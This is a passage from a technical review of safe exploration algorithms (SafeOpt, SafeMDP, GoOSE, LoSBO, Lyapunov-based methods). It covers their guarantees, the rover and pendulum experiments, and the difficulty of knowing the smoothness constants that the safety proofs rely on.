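Sui and colleagues tested whether it helps to try expanders, many of which are mediocre settings near the threshold. They compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, using 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid and 100 different seeds for each. The simpler rule was about as safe but found worse settings on average. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tried the unpromising settings at the edge of the set that would have let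 it certify better ones.

They also ran the algorithms on a database of film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had rated 5 out of 5, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from an algorithm without the safety test was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. A third test used muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal cord injuries for 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt did make unsafe choices in these two tests on real data, but only very rarely.

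### SafeMDP: the same idea for an agent that has to move

SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other, but a rover has to drive between squares, and every square on the way must be safe too. The rover may also reach a safe square that has no safe way out. SafeMDP (Turchetta et al., 2016) extends SafeOpt to deal with both problems. It explores only to learn where the agent can safely go, without considering reward.

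The algorithm assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and that outcomes are deterministic. Only the safety function $f$ is unknown. These assumptions are fairly plausible for a rover, because its map shows that driving north leads to the next square north, and the safety function covers whether the slope is too steep to try.

SafeMDP keeps two sets. The first, $S_t$, contains the states that meet the safety threshold according to the same rule as before:

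$$S_t = \{\, s \mid l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \geq h \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1} \,\}$$

The second, $\hat S_t$, contains the states that the agent may actually choose as destinations. They have to meet the threshold, and the agent has to be able to get there and back. Two operators express this. Write $s' \to s$ if some action leads from $s'$ to $s$. The reach operator adds to a set everything one step away from it:

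$$R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S) = \hat S \cup \{\, s \mid s' \to s \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S \,\}$$

The return operator adds those states in $S$ from which one step leads back into $\hat S$:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S, \hat S) = \hat S \cup \{\, s \in S \mid s \to s' \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S \,\}$$

A way back may take several steps, so the algorithm applies the return operator again and again until it adds nothing new. The result, $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S, \hat S)$, contains every state with a route back to $\hat S$ that stays inside $S$. The new set of destinations is then

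$$\hat S_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1})$$

A one-way move is therefore sometimes allowed. The rover may slide down a bank if it can drive back up by another route on which every square already meets the threshold.

The rest is close to SafeOpt. In each round SafeMDP does the following:

1. It updates the intervals and both sets.
2. It lists the expanders, the states in $\hat S_t$ where a high enough measurement would certify a state that is not yet in $S_t$.
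3. It picks the expander with the widest interval.
4. It finds the shortest path there through safe states with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths on a map. Such a path always exists, because the agent can travel safely between any two states in $\hat S_t$.
5. The agent drives there and takes a measurement.

It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

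In principle, SafeMDP's return check requires far less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's. Because the transitions are known, SafeMDP only has to trace paths on a map, whereas a test for $\delta$-safety has to average over possible worlds. Two conference reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues complained, with some justification, that the experiments did not compare the two methods.

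### A worked example on a line of cells

In this example, an agent moves along a row of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, spaced one unit apart. It can move one cell left or right, but the step from cell 2 to cell 3 is a fall it cannot climb back up. The threshold is 0, the agent assumes $L = 0.5$, and cell 0 is the safe seed.

Suppose measurements at cell 0 give a lower bound of 1.2 on the value there. The value can drop by at most 0.5 per cell, so it is at least 0.7 at cell 1 and at least 0.2 at cell 2, and both cells pass. Cell 3 does not pass because its value could be as low as −0.3.

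The agent now needs a better place to measure. If the upper bound at cell 0 is 1.4, measuring there again won't help, because even a true value of 1.4 would guarantee only −0.1 at cell 3. Cell 2 is closer to the unknown cells, and the agent is less certain about it. If its upper bound is 1.6, a measurement there could certify cell 3, so cell 2 is an expander. The agent drives there, measures, and obtains a lower bound of 0.9.

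| Cell | Guaranteed value, from cell 0 | Guaranteed value, from cell 2 | Way back to cell 0? | May the agent go there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | No | No |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | No | No |

Cell 3 now meets the threshold, with a guaranteed value of 0.4, so it enters $S_t$. But the agent could not get back from it, so the return operator keeps it out of $\hat S_t$, and the agent never goes there.

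The guarantee depends on $L$. If the function can change by 1 per cell, a value of 1.2 at cell 0 allows a value as low as −0.8 at cell 2. In that case the agent would have certified cell 2, driven there to measure it, and breached the threshold. With the correct constant, it would have certified only cell 1, whose lower bound is 0.2.

### The theorem and its conditions

Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP is safe and that it explores completely. The proof needs all of the following:

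- There are finitely many states, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads.
- The safety function is Lipschitz continuous, and the algorithm has the right constant $L$.
- The squared RKHS norm of the safety function is at most $B$, and the algorithm knows $B$.
- The measurement noise is bounded and averages zero, whatever has happened before.
- The seed contains at least one state, all its states are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving the seed.
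- The algorithm sets $\beta_t$ by a formula that contains $B$, the allowed failure probability $\delta$ and the information gain $\gamma_t$, which is the most that $t$ measurements can reveal about the function.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent ever passes through has $f(s) \geq h$.

The argument is short. The conditions on the norm, the noise and $\beta_t$ ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies inside all the intervals, in every state and every round. Suppose that it does. The seed is safe by assumption. If every state certified so far is safe, take a new state $s$ that passes the test because of some certified state $s'$:

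$$h \;\leq\; l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\leq\; f(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\leq\; f(s)$$

The first inequality is the test, the second holds because the interval contains the true value, and the third follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant. So $s$ is safe too, and the same step applies to each state after it.

The failure probability is counted only once, for the confidence intervals, so a million more steps inside the certified set don't add to the risk. But failures are not independent, because a wrong interval at one state may lead the algorithm to wrongly certify a whole region.

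"Complete" exploration has a narrower meaning than the word suggests. Let $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ be the set that the agent would end up with if it could learn $f$ to within $\epsilon$ at every state it has certified, and kept expanding from the seed $S_0$ under the same rules until nothing changed. Let $\bar R_0(S_0)$ be the same set with perfect knowledge of $f$ at those states. The theorem states that after finitely many measurements

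$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat S_t \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

A safe plateau on the far side of an unsafe ridge lies outside both sets, so the agent never finds it, but its exploration still counts as complete. No cautious algorithm could do better in that case.

The agent can also miss places it could have reached safely. Suppose the row of cells has no fall and the true safety value is 0.4 everywhere. Every cell is safe, but 0.4 minus 0.5 is below zero, so the agent can't certify the cell next to the seed even if it measures the seed perfectly, and it stays where it started. Under the theorem, this counts as complete exploration, because both sets are defined using $L$. A larger $L$ makes the guarantee safer but shrinks the set it covers. A finer grid helps because the first step away from the seed is shorter. With cells 0.1 units apart, the same agent could move freely.

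The theorem also limits how long all this takes. Exploration is complete by the smallest $t^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\,\gamma_{t^*}} \;\geq\; \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of safely reachable states and $C$ depends only on the noise. Halving $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side four times as large, and so multiplies the number of measurements by more than four, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also grow with $t$. The number of states and the information gain both tend to rise steeply with the number of state variables.

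By a very similar theorem, SafeOpt finds a setting within $\epsilon$ of the best one it can reach safely from its seed. The best reachable setting may be much worse than the best one overall.

### The 2016 Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on their patch of Mars with one state for each one-metre square, where Moldovan and Abbeel had used 20-metre squares. The SafeMDP rover started on fairly flat ground and could move in four directions.

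Safety here depends on the move as well as the place, because a slope that is too steep to climb may be safe to descend. The algorithm certifies states, so they added an extra state for each action, between the square where the rover takes it and the square where it leads. The safety value of that extra state is the drop in height along the move. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, or about 58 centimetres per metre, but they set the threshold at 25 degrees, or about 47 centimetres per metre, to leave a margin.

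The rover took 525 measurements, one per iteration, or one for every sixteen squares of the map. It explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe move. It drove around the crater without entering it. Some safe moves near the edge remained uncertified because the Gaussian process needed more data there.

Four other explorers each lacked some part of the method. The first two are the ones described earlier, which made only one of the two safety checks:

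| Explorer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Checks the slope but not the way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Checks the way back but not the slope | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Moves at random | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Checks both, but measures wherever it is most uncertain instead of at expanders | Stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the reachable area |

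The last row is probably the most informative, since that explorer had the same safety checks and number of iterations as SafeMDP. It measured safe moves for which its estimates were uncertain, whether or not the results could expand the safe set.

This is good evidence that each part of the method has an effect. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the rover did not run exactly the algorithm the theorem covers. It certified a move whenever the move's own interval lay above the threshold, and used $L$ only to pick expanders. Sui and colleagues had suggested this shortcut for SafeOpt. It is reasonable, since a Gaussian process already uses measurements to predict nearby values, but the proof of SafeMDP's safety relies on the Lipschitz rule. The rover also used a fixed confidence multiplier of 2 instead of the theorem's formula, and the experiment used only one map. SafeOpt has the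 same gap between proof and practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of used a heuristic for the intervals.

### GoOSE: exploring only where a goal requires it

SafeMDP explores everything it can reach, even if the rover only needs to reach one particular rock. In the row of cells, suppose the upper bound at cell 2 is 1.3 after the measurement there. A true value of 1.3 would certify cell 4, so cell 2 is still an expander, and the agent may keep measuring there to find out whether cell 4 is safe. This effort is wasted, because cell 4 lies beyond the fall and the agent could never use the answer. SafeMDP can also send a rover back and forth between distant corners of the map, because it always goes to the most uncertain expander, however far away.

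*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), an algorithm that chooses what to measure based on a goal. It is an add-on to another algorithm, which need not account for safety. That algorithm proposes a target, and GoOSE determines whether the agent can reach it safely.

For this it keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that are certainly safe if every value is as low as its interval allows, and corresponds to SafeMDP's $\hat S_t$. The optimistic set contains the states that could still turn out to be certifiable if the values are as high as the intervals allow, less the accuracy $\epsilon$. Both sets take the ways there and back into account. GoOSE then proceeds as follows:

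1. The other algorithm proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the states whose safety is still open by how much they matter for reaching the target. One way is to rank them by the cost of the cheapest path from each to the target through the optimistic set.
4. It takes the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the pessimistic set could certify, and measures at the most uncertain place that could do so.
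5. It updates both sets. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic set, the agent cannot certify it at the chosen accuracy, and GoOSE asks for another target. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

If the target in the row of cells is cell 2, GoOSE takes no further measurements once cell 2 is certain to be safe.

GoOSE also removes a smaller inefficiency in SafeMDP, whose reach operator extends $\hat S_t$ by only one step per round. After the measurements at cell 0, for example, cell 1 becomes a possible destination immediately, but cell 2 has to wait for the next round, although the agent already knows enough to go there. In a chain of $m$ cells where each lower bound certifies the next cell, SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds to include them all, while GoOSE needs one because it repeats the expansion until the set stops changing.

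GoOSE's safety guarantee is of the same kind as SafeMDP's and rests on nearly the same assumptions. It holds however GoOSE ranks the states, so a poor ranking slows exploration but doesn't make it unsafe. The upper bound on the number of measurements also has the same form as SafeMDP's, so the proof doesn't show that GoOSE needs fewer measurements in the worst case. The evidence for its advantage comes from experiments.

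Turchetta and colleagues first compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 artificial grid worlds, each 20 to 90 squares on a side, where the task was to find a safe path from one square to another. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements. They then used 64 pairs of start and goal on 16 maps of Mars, each 100 to 150 squares on a side, with squares 10 metres wide. The table gives the results for GoOSE and for SEO, an earlier algorithm that plans for low cost, as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

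| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding a first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO needed much less exploration than SafeMDP, but it took over five times as long to compute each step. It is also not guaranteed to find a path when one exists, whereas GoOSE is. The comparison with SafeMDP is a little unfair because SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account. The savings in exploration would be much smaller for a rover that had to map the whole area.

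The same idea helps in problems without movement. On random functions of one and two variables, GoOSE combined with an ordinary optimizer found good settings faster than SafeOpt. The advantage was larger with two variables because the edge of the safe set then contains more points that are irrelevant to the optimum.

Two features of the Mars tests made them easier than a real mission. Before each run, Turchetta and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map, which they suggest could come from satellite images. They also defined safety by the steepness of a slope regardless of direction, so any safe move was also safe in reverse. No rover in these tests could drive into a crater and be unable to climb out, so the return check was redundant.

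## Whether the smoothness constants can be known

The safety proofs of SafeOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE hold only if the user supplies a large enough confidence multiplier, which requires a valid upper bound on the RKHS norm. If either number is too small, the algorithm may certify an unsafe point as safe. This can happen even with a single variable, where the size of the state space is not yet a problem.

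### The interval in the theorem and the interval in the experiment

For SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues took their multiplier from an earlier theorem on optimization with Gaussian processes:

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ bounds the square of the norm, $\gamma_t$ is the information gain, and $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ multiplies the standard deviation. For the rover's 525 measurements, suppose the allowed failure probability $\delta$ is 0.05 and the information gain is only 1. Then, leaving out the norm for now,

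$$\ln\frac{525}{0.05} \approx 9.259, \qquad 9.259^3 \approx 793.8, \qquad 300 \times 793.8 = 238{,}140, \qquad \sqrt{238{,}140} \approx 488$$

The theorem therefore requires an interval of roughly 490 standard deviations on each side of the prediction. A norm of 10 would add only 200 to the 238,140. The experiment's fixed $\beta_t$ of 2 gives, by the same definition, an interval of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, standard deviations on each side.

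On level ground, the rover can certify a move if its interval for the change in height excludes a climb of more than 47 centimetres. This requires the standard deviation of the estimated change to be at most 33 centimetres with a multiplier of 1.41, but at most 1 millimetre with a multiplier of 488. Each height measurement has a noise of 7.5 centimetres. The assumed information gain is also too low, because under the rover's settings a single height measurement has a gain of about 4.9, which would put the multiplier above 1,000.

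Turchetta and colleagues explain that they aimed for safety at each iteration because a guarantee over all steps jointly makes the rover very conservative. Even for safety at each iteration, 1.41 is low, since a normally distributed value falls more than 1.41 standard deviations below its mean about 8 percent of the time. They also report that they had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration.

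Later theorems need much narrower intervals. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a bound that they derive from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. For the small noise levels in their experiments it amounts to

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

In this version $B$ bounds the norm itself, and $\beta_t$ multiplies the standard deviation directly. $R$ limits the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, and $K_t$ contains the kernel's values for every pair of measured points. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gained from the measurements. With $R = \sqrt{\lambda}$, an information gain of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $\sqrt{2 + 5.99} \approx 2.8$. If $B = 10$, the multiplier is 12.8.

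That number is usable, but most of it now comes from the norm, which hardly mattered in the old formula because the factor of 300 outweighed it.

### Why nobody can look up the norm

One can think of a kernel as a bump of fixed width, and of a function as a sum of such bumps with different heights and positions. For a function $f = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(\cdot, x_i)$, the norm is

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

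If the kernel equals 1 at its peak, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. A function that changes rapidly has a much larger norm, because building it takes tall bumps that nearly cancel. If a function equals 1 at one point and −1 at another, and the kernel gives the two points a correlation of $\rho$, its norm is at least $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$. This bound is 1.4 for distant points with no correlation, 4.5 for a correlation of 0.9, and 14.1 for a correlation of 0.99.

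The norm therefore depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norms of some simple functions under three kernels of increasing smoothness. Between −1 and 1, $\sin(2\pi x)$ has a norm of 4.5 under the first kernel, 21.2 under the second and 64.7 under the third. $|x|$, which has a kink at zero, has a norm of 1.5 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the other two.

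An engineer may know how sharply a robot's response can change, or which frequencies make it shake. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let the engineer derive an upper bound from such knowledge. One description writes the norm as an integral over the function's frequencies, weighting high frequencies most. This explains what makes a norm large, but calculating it requires the function's whole spectrum, and the algorithm has not yet learned the function. Other descriptions require exact function values at more and more points.

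In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that no one can at present bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge. They consider it harmless in most cases to assume only that the norm is finite. Much of the theory of kernel methods needs only that assumption, which may be why the difficulty of bounding the norm attracted little attention in safe optimization.

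Recent papers still assume a known RKHS norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the usual assumptions about noise but keeps this one. Vignola and colleagues also use an RKHS norm to bound the gap between their prior model and the real system.

### What a wrong constant does

Fiedler and colleagues tested the common multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions of one variable, each defined between −2 and 2 with a norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, a function left this interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

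A standard deviation that large is close to the maximum possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, so the interval must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for most others. The test was also harsher than SafeOpt's usual conditions, because SafeOpt relies on its intervals mainly near places it has already measured. In the test, all measurements came from between 0 and 1, but the check covered the whole range. Far from any data, the interval is two standard deviations around zero, and a function with a norm of 10 can easily exceed that.

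Their next experiment therefore matters more. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with a Lipschitz constant 10 percent above the true one. With a multiplier of 2, it made unsafe queries in 2,862 runs. With the newer bound, the correct norm and $\delta = 0.01$, it made none. When they set the norm to 2.5 instead of 10, it made unsafe queries in 1,338 runs, although $\delta = 0.01$ allows only about 100.

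This function was the worst of a hundred. The results for all of them are less alarming, but they reveal a second problem:

| What SafeOpt assumed | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm of 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
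| Norm of 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

(Performance is how far the chosen setting lies above the safety threshold, as a share of what the best setting would achieve.)

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the permitted 1 percent. That is not enough for the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for every function separately. An engineer with one robot has only one function, which might be the one with the highest rate of unsafe runs.

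The last two columns show why a very high guess does not solve the problem. Even with the correct norm, the algorithm was too cautious to leave its starting point in almost a third of the runs, and with twice the norm this rose to two thirds. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a guess of five times the true norm left the algorithm unable to certify anything. A user who has no idea of the norm also cannot tell which guesses are high.

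### The case for the heuristics

The best argument for a fixed multiplier is its success on real machines. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to tune their quadrotor, and other groups have reported success with 3 or 4. On the random test functions of Fiedler and colleagues, the average rate of unsafe runs was only 4 percent, and those functions may well be more irregular than the response of a well-designed controller. Fixed multipliers are also standard in ordinary controller tuning, where safety during the search is not the main concern. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that they are more popular than theory-based multipliers, which can lead to too much exploration.

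Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed multiplier can be a useful heuristic. But they object that SafeOpt is meant for tasks where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable, so the multiplier has to be right before the first trial. If an engineer finds a good value by trial and error, the errors happen during that search, which is part of the learning. A value that worked on earlier robots is not guaranteed to suit a new one. They conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it, is cautious but does not enforce a hard safety limit.

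This seems right, and how much it matters depends on how bad a failure would be. A cautious algorithm with a good record may be enough for a lab that can replace a broken propeller, but that record is little reassurance to a patient receiving spinal stimulation. Published successes also make it hard to tell how many trials went wrong while someone was choosing the settings. Turchetta and colleagues could tune their kernel because they were working with a simulation of Mars.

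### A slope limit instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety does not depend on the norm at all. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO, keeps most of SafeOpt but changes the rule for certifying new settings. Suppose the algorithm tries setting $x_t$ and measures $y_t$, and the measurement error is never larger than $E$. It then certifies every setting $x$ with

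$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t, x) \geq h$$

The proof is the one for SafeMDP, with $y_t - E$ in place of the interval's lower end:

$$f(x) \;\geq\; f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\geq\; y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\geq\; h$$

If the starting settings are safe, every later one is too. This holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

Suppose the earlier row of cells has a threshold of 0, $L = 0.5$ and a measurement error of at most 0.1. A measurement of 1.2 at cell 0 guarantees a value of at least 1.1 there, 0.6 at cell 1, 0.1 at cell 2 and −0.4 at cell 3. The algorithm certifies the first three cells, whatever the Gaussian process predicts.

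The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next. If its kernel or multiplier is wrong, the search may be slow, but it stays safe. An engineer can therefore adjust the multiplier during the run, which would be dangerous in SafeOpt.

In the same tests on 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe queries and failed to start in only 0.018 percent of runs. Its final performance was 90.90 percent, better than SafeOpt's under any of the four assumptions, probably because LoSBO could use an optimistic multiplier of 2 without risk. Fiedler and colleagues also tested LoSBO with wrong kernels and wrong length scales, but always with a correct $L$, so these results don't show how it performs when $L$ is wrong.

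LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting it can safely reach. The proof of that guarantee depends on the Gaussian process helping to expand the safe set, which it does not do in LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they did not encounter one.

The rule also relies on a noise bound $E$, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite $E$ is strictly correct for it. The rule subtracts the full $E$ from every measurement, even if the algorithm has measured the same setting many times and could average out most of the error. A safe setting whose true value is just above the threshold can also give a measurement below it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. To avoid these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues set $E$ to twice the true noise bound in their experiments.

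The remaining constant is the Lipschitz constant $L$. Engineers can at least interpret it, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues object that $L$ is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm.

In a simple system from their paper, the state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, a disturbance shrinks to almost nothing if $a = 0.9999$ but grows about 22,000-fold if $a = 1.0001$. If safety depends on how far the system ends up from its resting point, that distance changes very steeply with $a$ at the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. A correct $L$ has to be at least as large as that slope, and the algorithm would then barely move.

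### Can an algorithm estimate the norm safely?

Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm. Many functions pass through any finite set of points. A computer can find the one with the smallest norm, but the true function's norm may be larger.

Wenzel and colleagues extrapolate from these lower bounds. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, track how the smallest possible norm grows, and fit a curve to find where it levels off. For certain kernels, they prove that how fast the norm levels off depends on how smooth the function is, which gives the extrapolation a theoretical basis that earlier attempts lacked. On test functions with known norms, the estimates were accurate to within a fraction of a percent. One of their two algorithms is meant to give an upper bound, but for $\sin(2\pi x)$ under the roughest kernel it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true value of 4.49880.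 The error is negligible, but it shows that the result is only an estimate, so a cautious user should add a margin.

The method needs up to 513 noise-free measurements for one variable and 6,561 for two, and every point must be safe to measure. An engineer replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation can meet these requirements by querying the slow controller on a computer as often as necessary. A rover cannot, because it would have to take measurements all over the terrain before knowing where it is safe to do so.

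Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm during the exploration itself. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. Each is a sum of at least 500 kernel bumps, most of them with random heights and positions.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts the results.
3. It discards a limited number of the largest norms, roughly 80 with their settings, and takes the largest one left as its bound. (A neural network also makes an estimate, which can raise the bound but plays no part in the proof.)

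As measurements accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely, and the bound tightens. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured points, because a function may be smooth there and rough elsewhere.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the new algorithm underestimated the norm twice. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries with an assumed norm of 1 and did not find the optimum in the available time with an assumed norm of 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without making unsafe queries. It also tuned two parameters of a real balancing pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

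The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the settings in the experiments, the bound on the norm holds with probability 0.9 and the intervals with probability 0.99, so the proof guarantees a safe run with probability of only about 89 percent. The proof also assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same population as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this amounts to having access to nature's probability distribution, which nobody has. The 200 test functions were also sums of kernel bumps, like the generated functions, so they were a fairly easy test of this assumption. The pendulum was a harder test, but it is only one machine.

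A more basic problem is that a safe algorithm measures only inside its certified set, while Tokmak and colleagues themselves expect functions to be roughest in the unsafe regions. The measurements cannot rule out a sharp drop just outside the set, so an estimate of the norm low enough to let the algorithm step outside may be too low. Estimating the norm locally does not help, because the next step crosses the boundary. The same argument applies to estimates of the Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and colleagues reject because the queries needed to make them would also have to be safe.

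*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that needs neither constant. The engineer instead supplies a random model that can generate plausible functions, including ones with sudden jumps. The algorithm generates many functions that fit the measurements and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as the ends of the interval. This method also tuned a real pendulum without an unsafe trial.

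An engineer may find it easier to judge whether sample curves look realistic than to guess a norm. But the guarantee now covers only functions drawn from the model, and the real system may not be one of them. If the model doesn't include abrupt drops, the algorithm has no protection against one. The engineer has to know about such drops from another source, perhaps a simulator or similar machines that have already failed.

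## Lyapunov and barrier functions for systems with unknown dynamics

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the result of each action is known, and they have to learn which states are safe. For many machines, engineers know which states are unsafe but can't predict exactly what an action will do. A balancing robot must not fall over, for example, but how far it tips after a given push from its motors depends on friction, wear and its precise mass. The robot's state is also continuous, so the algorithm can't trace paths from state to state as SafeMDP does.

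Each measurement now shows where one action led from one state. It may take many steps to find out whether the action was safe, and a prediction that far ahead accumulates the errors of every step. Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid the long prediction because the engineer only has to check how the function's value changes over a single step.

### Why a falling value keeps a pendulum in place

Consider a pendulum one metre long, hanging from a pivot with some friction. Its state has two variables, the angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the speed $w$ of the weight. Its energy in joules per kilogram is

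$$v = 9.81\,(1-\cos\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

The pendulum has an energy of 1.31 when released from rest at 30 degrees. Reaching 40 degrees would require at least 2.30. Friction only removes energy, so the pendulum can never reach 40 degrees, and we can show this without calculating its path.

A Lyapunov function, which falls at every step under a given policy, generalizes energy. It is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. A level set contains all states whose value is at most some level $m$:

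$$V(m) = \{\, s \mid v(s) \leq m \,\}$$

For $m = 1.31$, the pendulum's level set includes an angle of 20 degrees at 1.1 metres per second, but not at 1.5. Suppose the value falls at every step from every state in $V(m)$ except the target. A state in the set has a value of at most $m$, so the next state has a lower value and is also in the set, as are all later states. If the dynamics are also continuous, the system eventually settles at the target, and $V(m)$ is a region of attraction.

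This argument works only if the region checked is a level set of the Lyapunov function. If an engineer checked the decrease in the function only inside a rectangle of angles and speeds, the system could leave the rectangle for a state where the function is lower but its decrease is unchecked.

For an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to balance upright, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the total future cost of returning to upright as the Lyapunov function. Energy doesn't work as one because a motionless pendulum has the most energy at the top. Each time step spent away from upright has a positive cost, and the remaining total decreases by that amount. This is exactly true only if the total is computed from the real dynamics. A total computed from an imperfect model is only a candidate, and the algorithm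 has to determine in which states it actually decreases.

### Certifying a region with a learned model

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a part the engineer knows and an unknown error:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) = h(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $f$ stands for the dynamics, no longer for a safety function. The prior model $h$ comes from physics, and a Gaussian process learns the error $g$ from measurements. For any state and action, the Gaussian process gives a predicted next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. If $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function, the function's value at the next state is at most

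$$u_n(s,a) = v(\mu_n(s,a)) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

where $\beta_n$ is the confidence multiplier. (The full algorithm also keeps the tightest bound from earlier rounds.)

If $u_n$ is below $v(s)$, the value falls even in the worst plausible case. But the algorithm cannot check this at infinitely many states, so it covers the state space with a grid in which every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. At each grid point it demands a larger fall:

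$$u_n(s, \pi(s)) < v(s) - \big(L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v\big)\,\tau$$

$L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The margin covers the possible differences between a grid point and a state at distance $\tau$ from it. The current value can differ by at most $L_v\tau$. The policy's action can differ by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the next state can differ by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$ and its value by at most $L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$.

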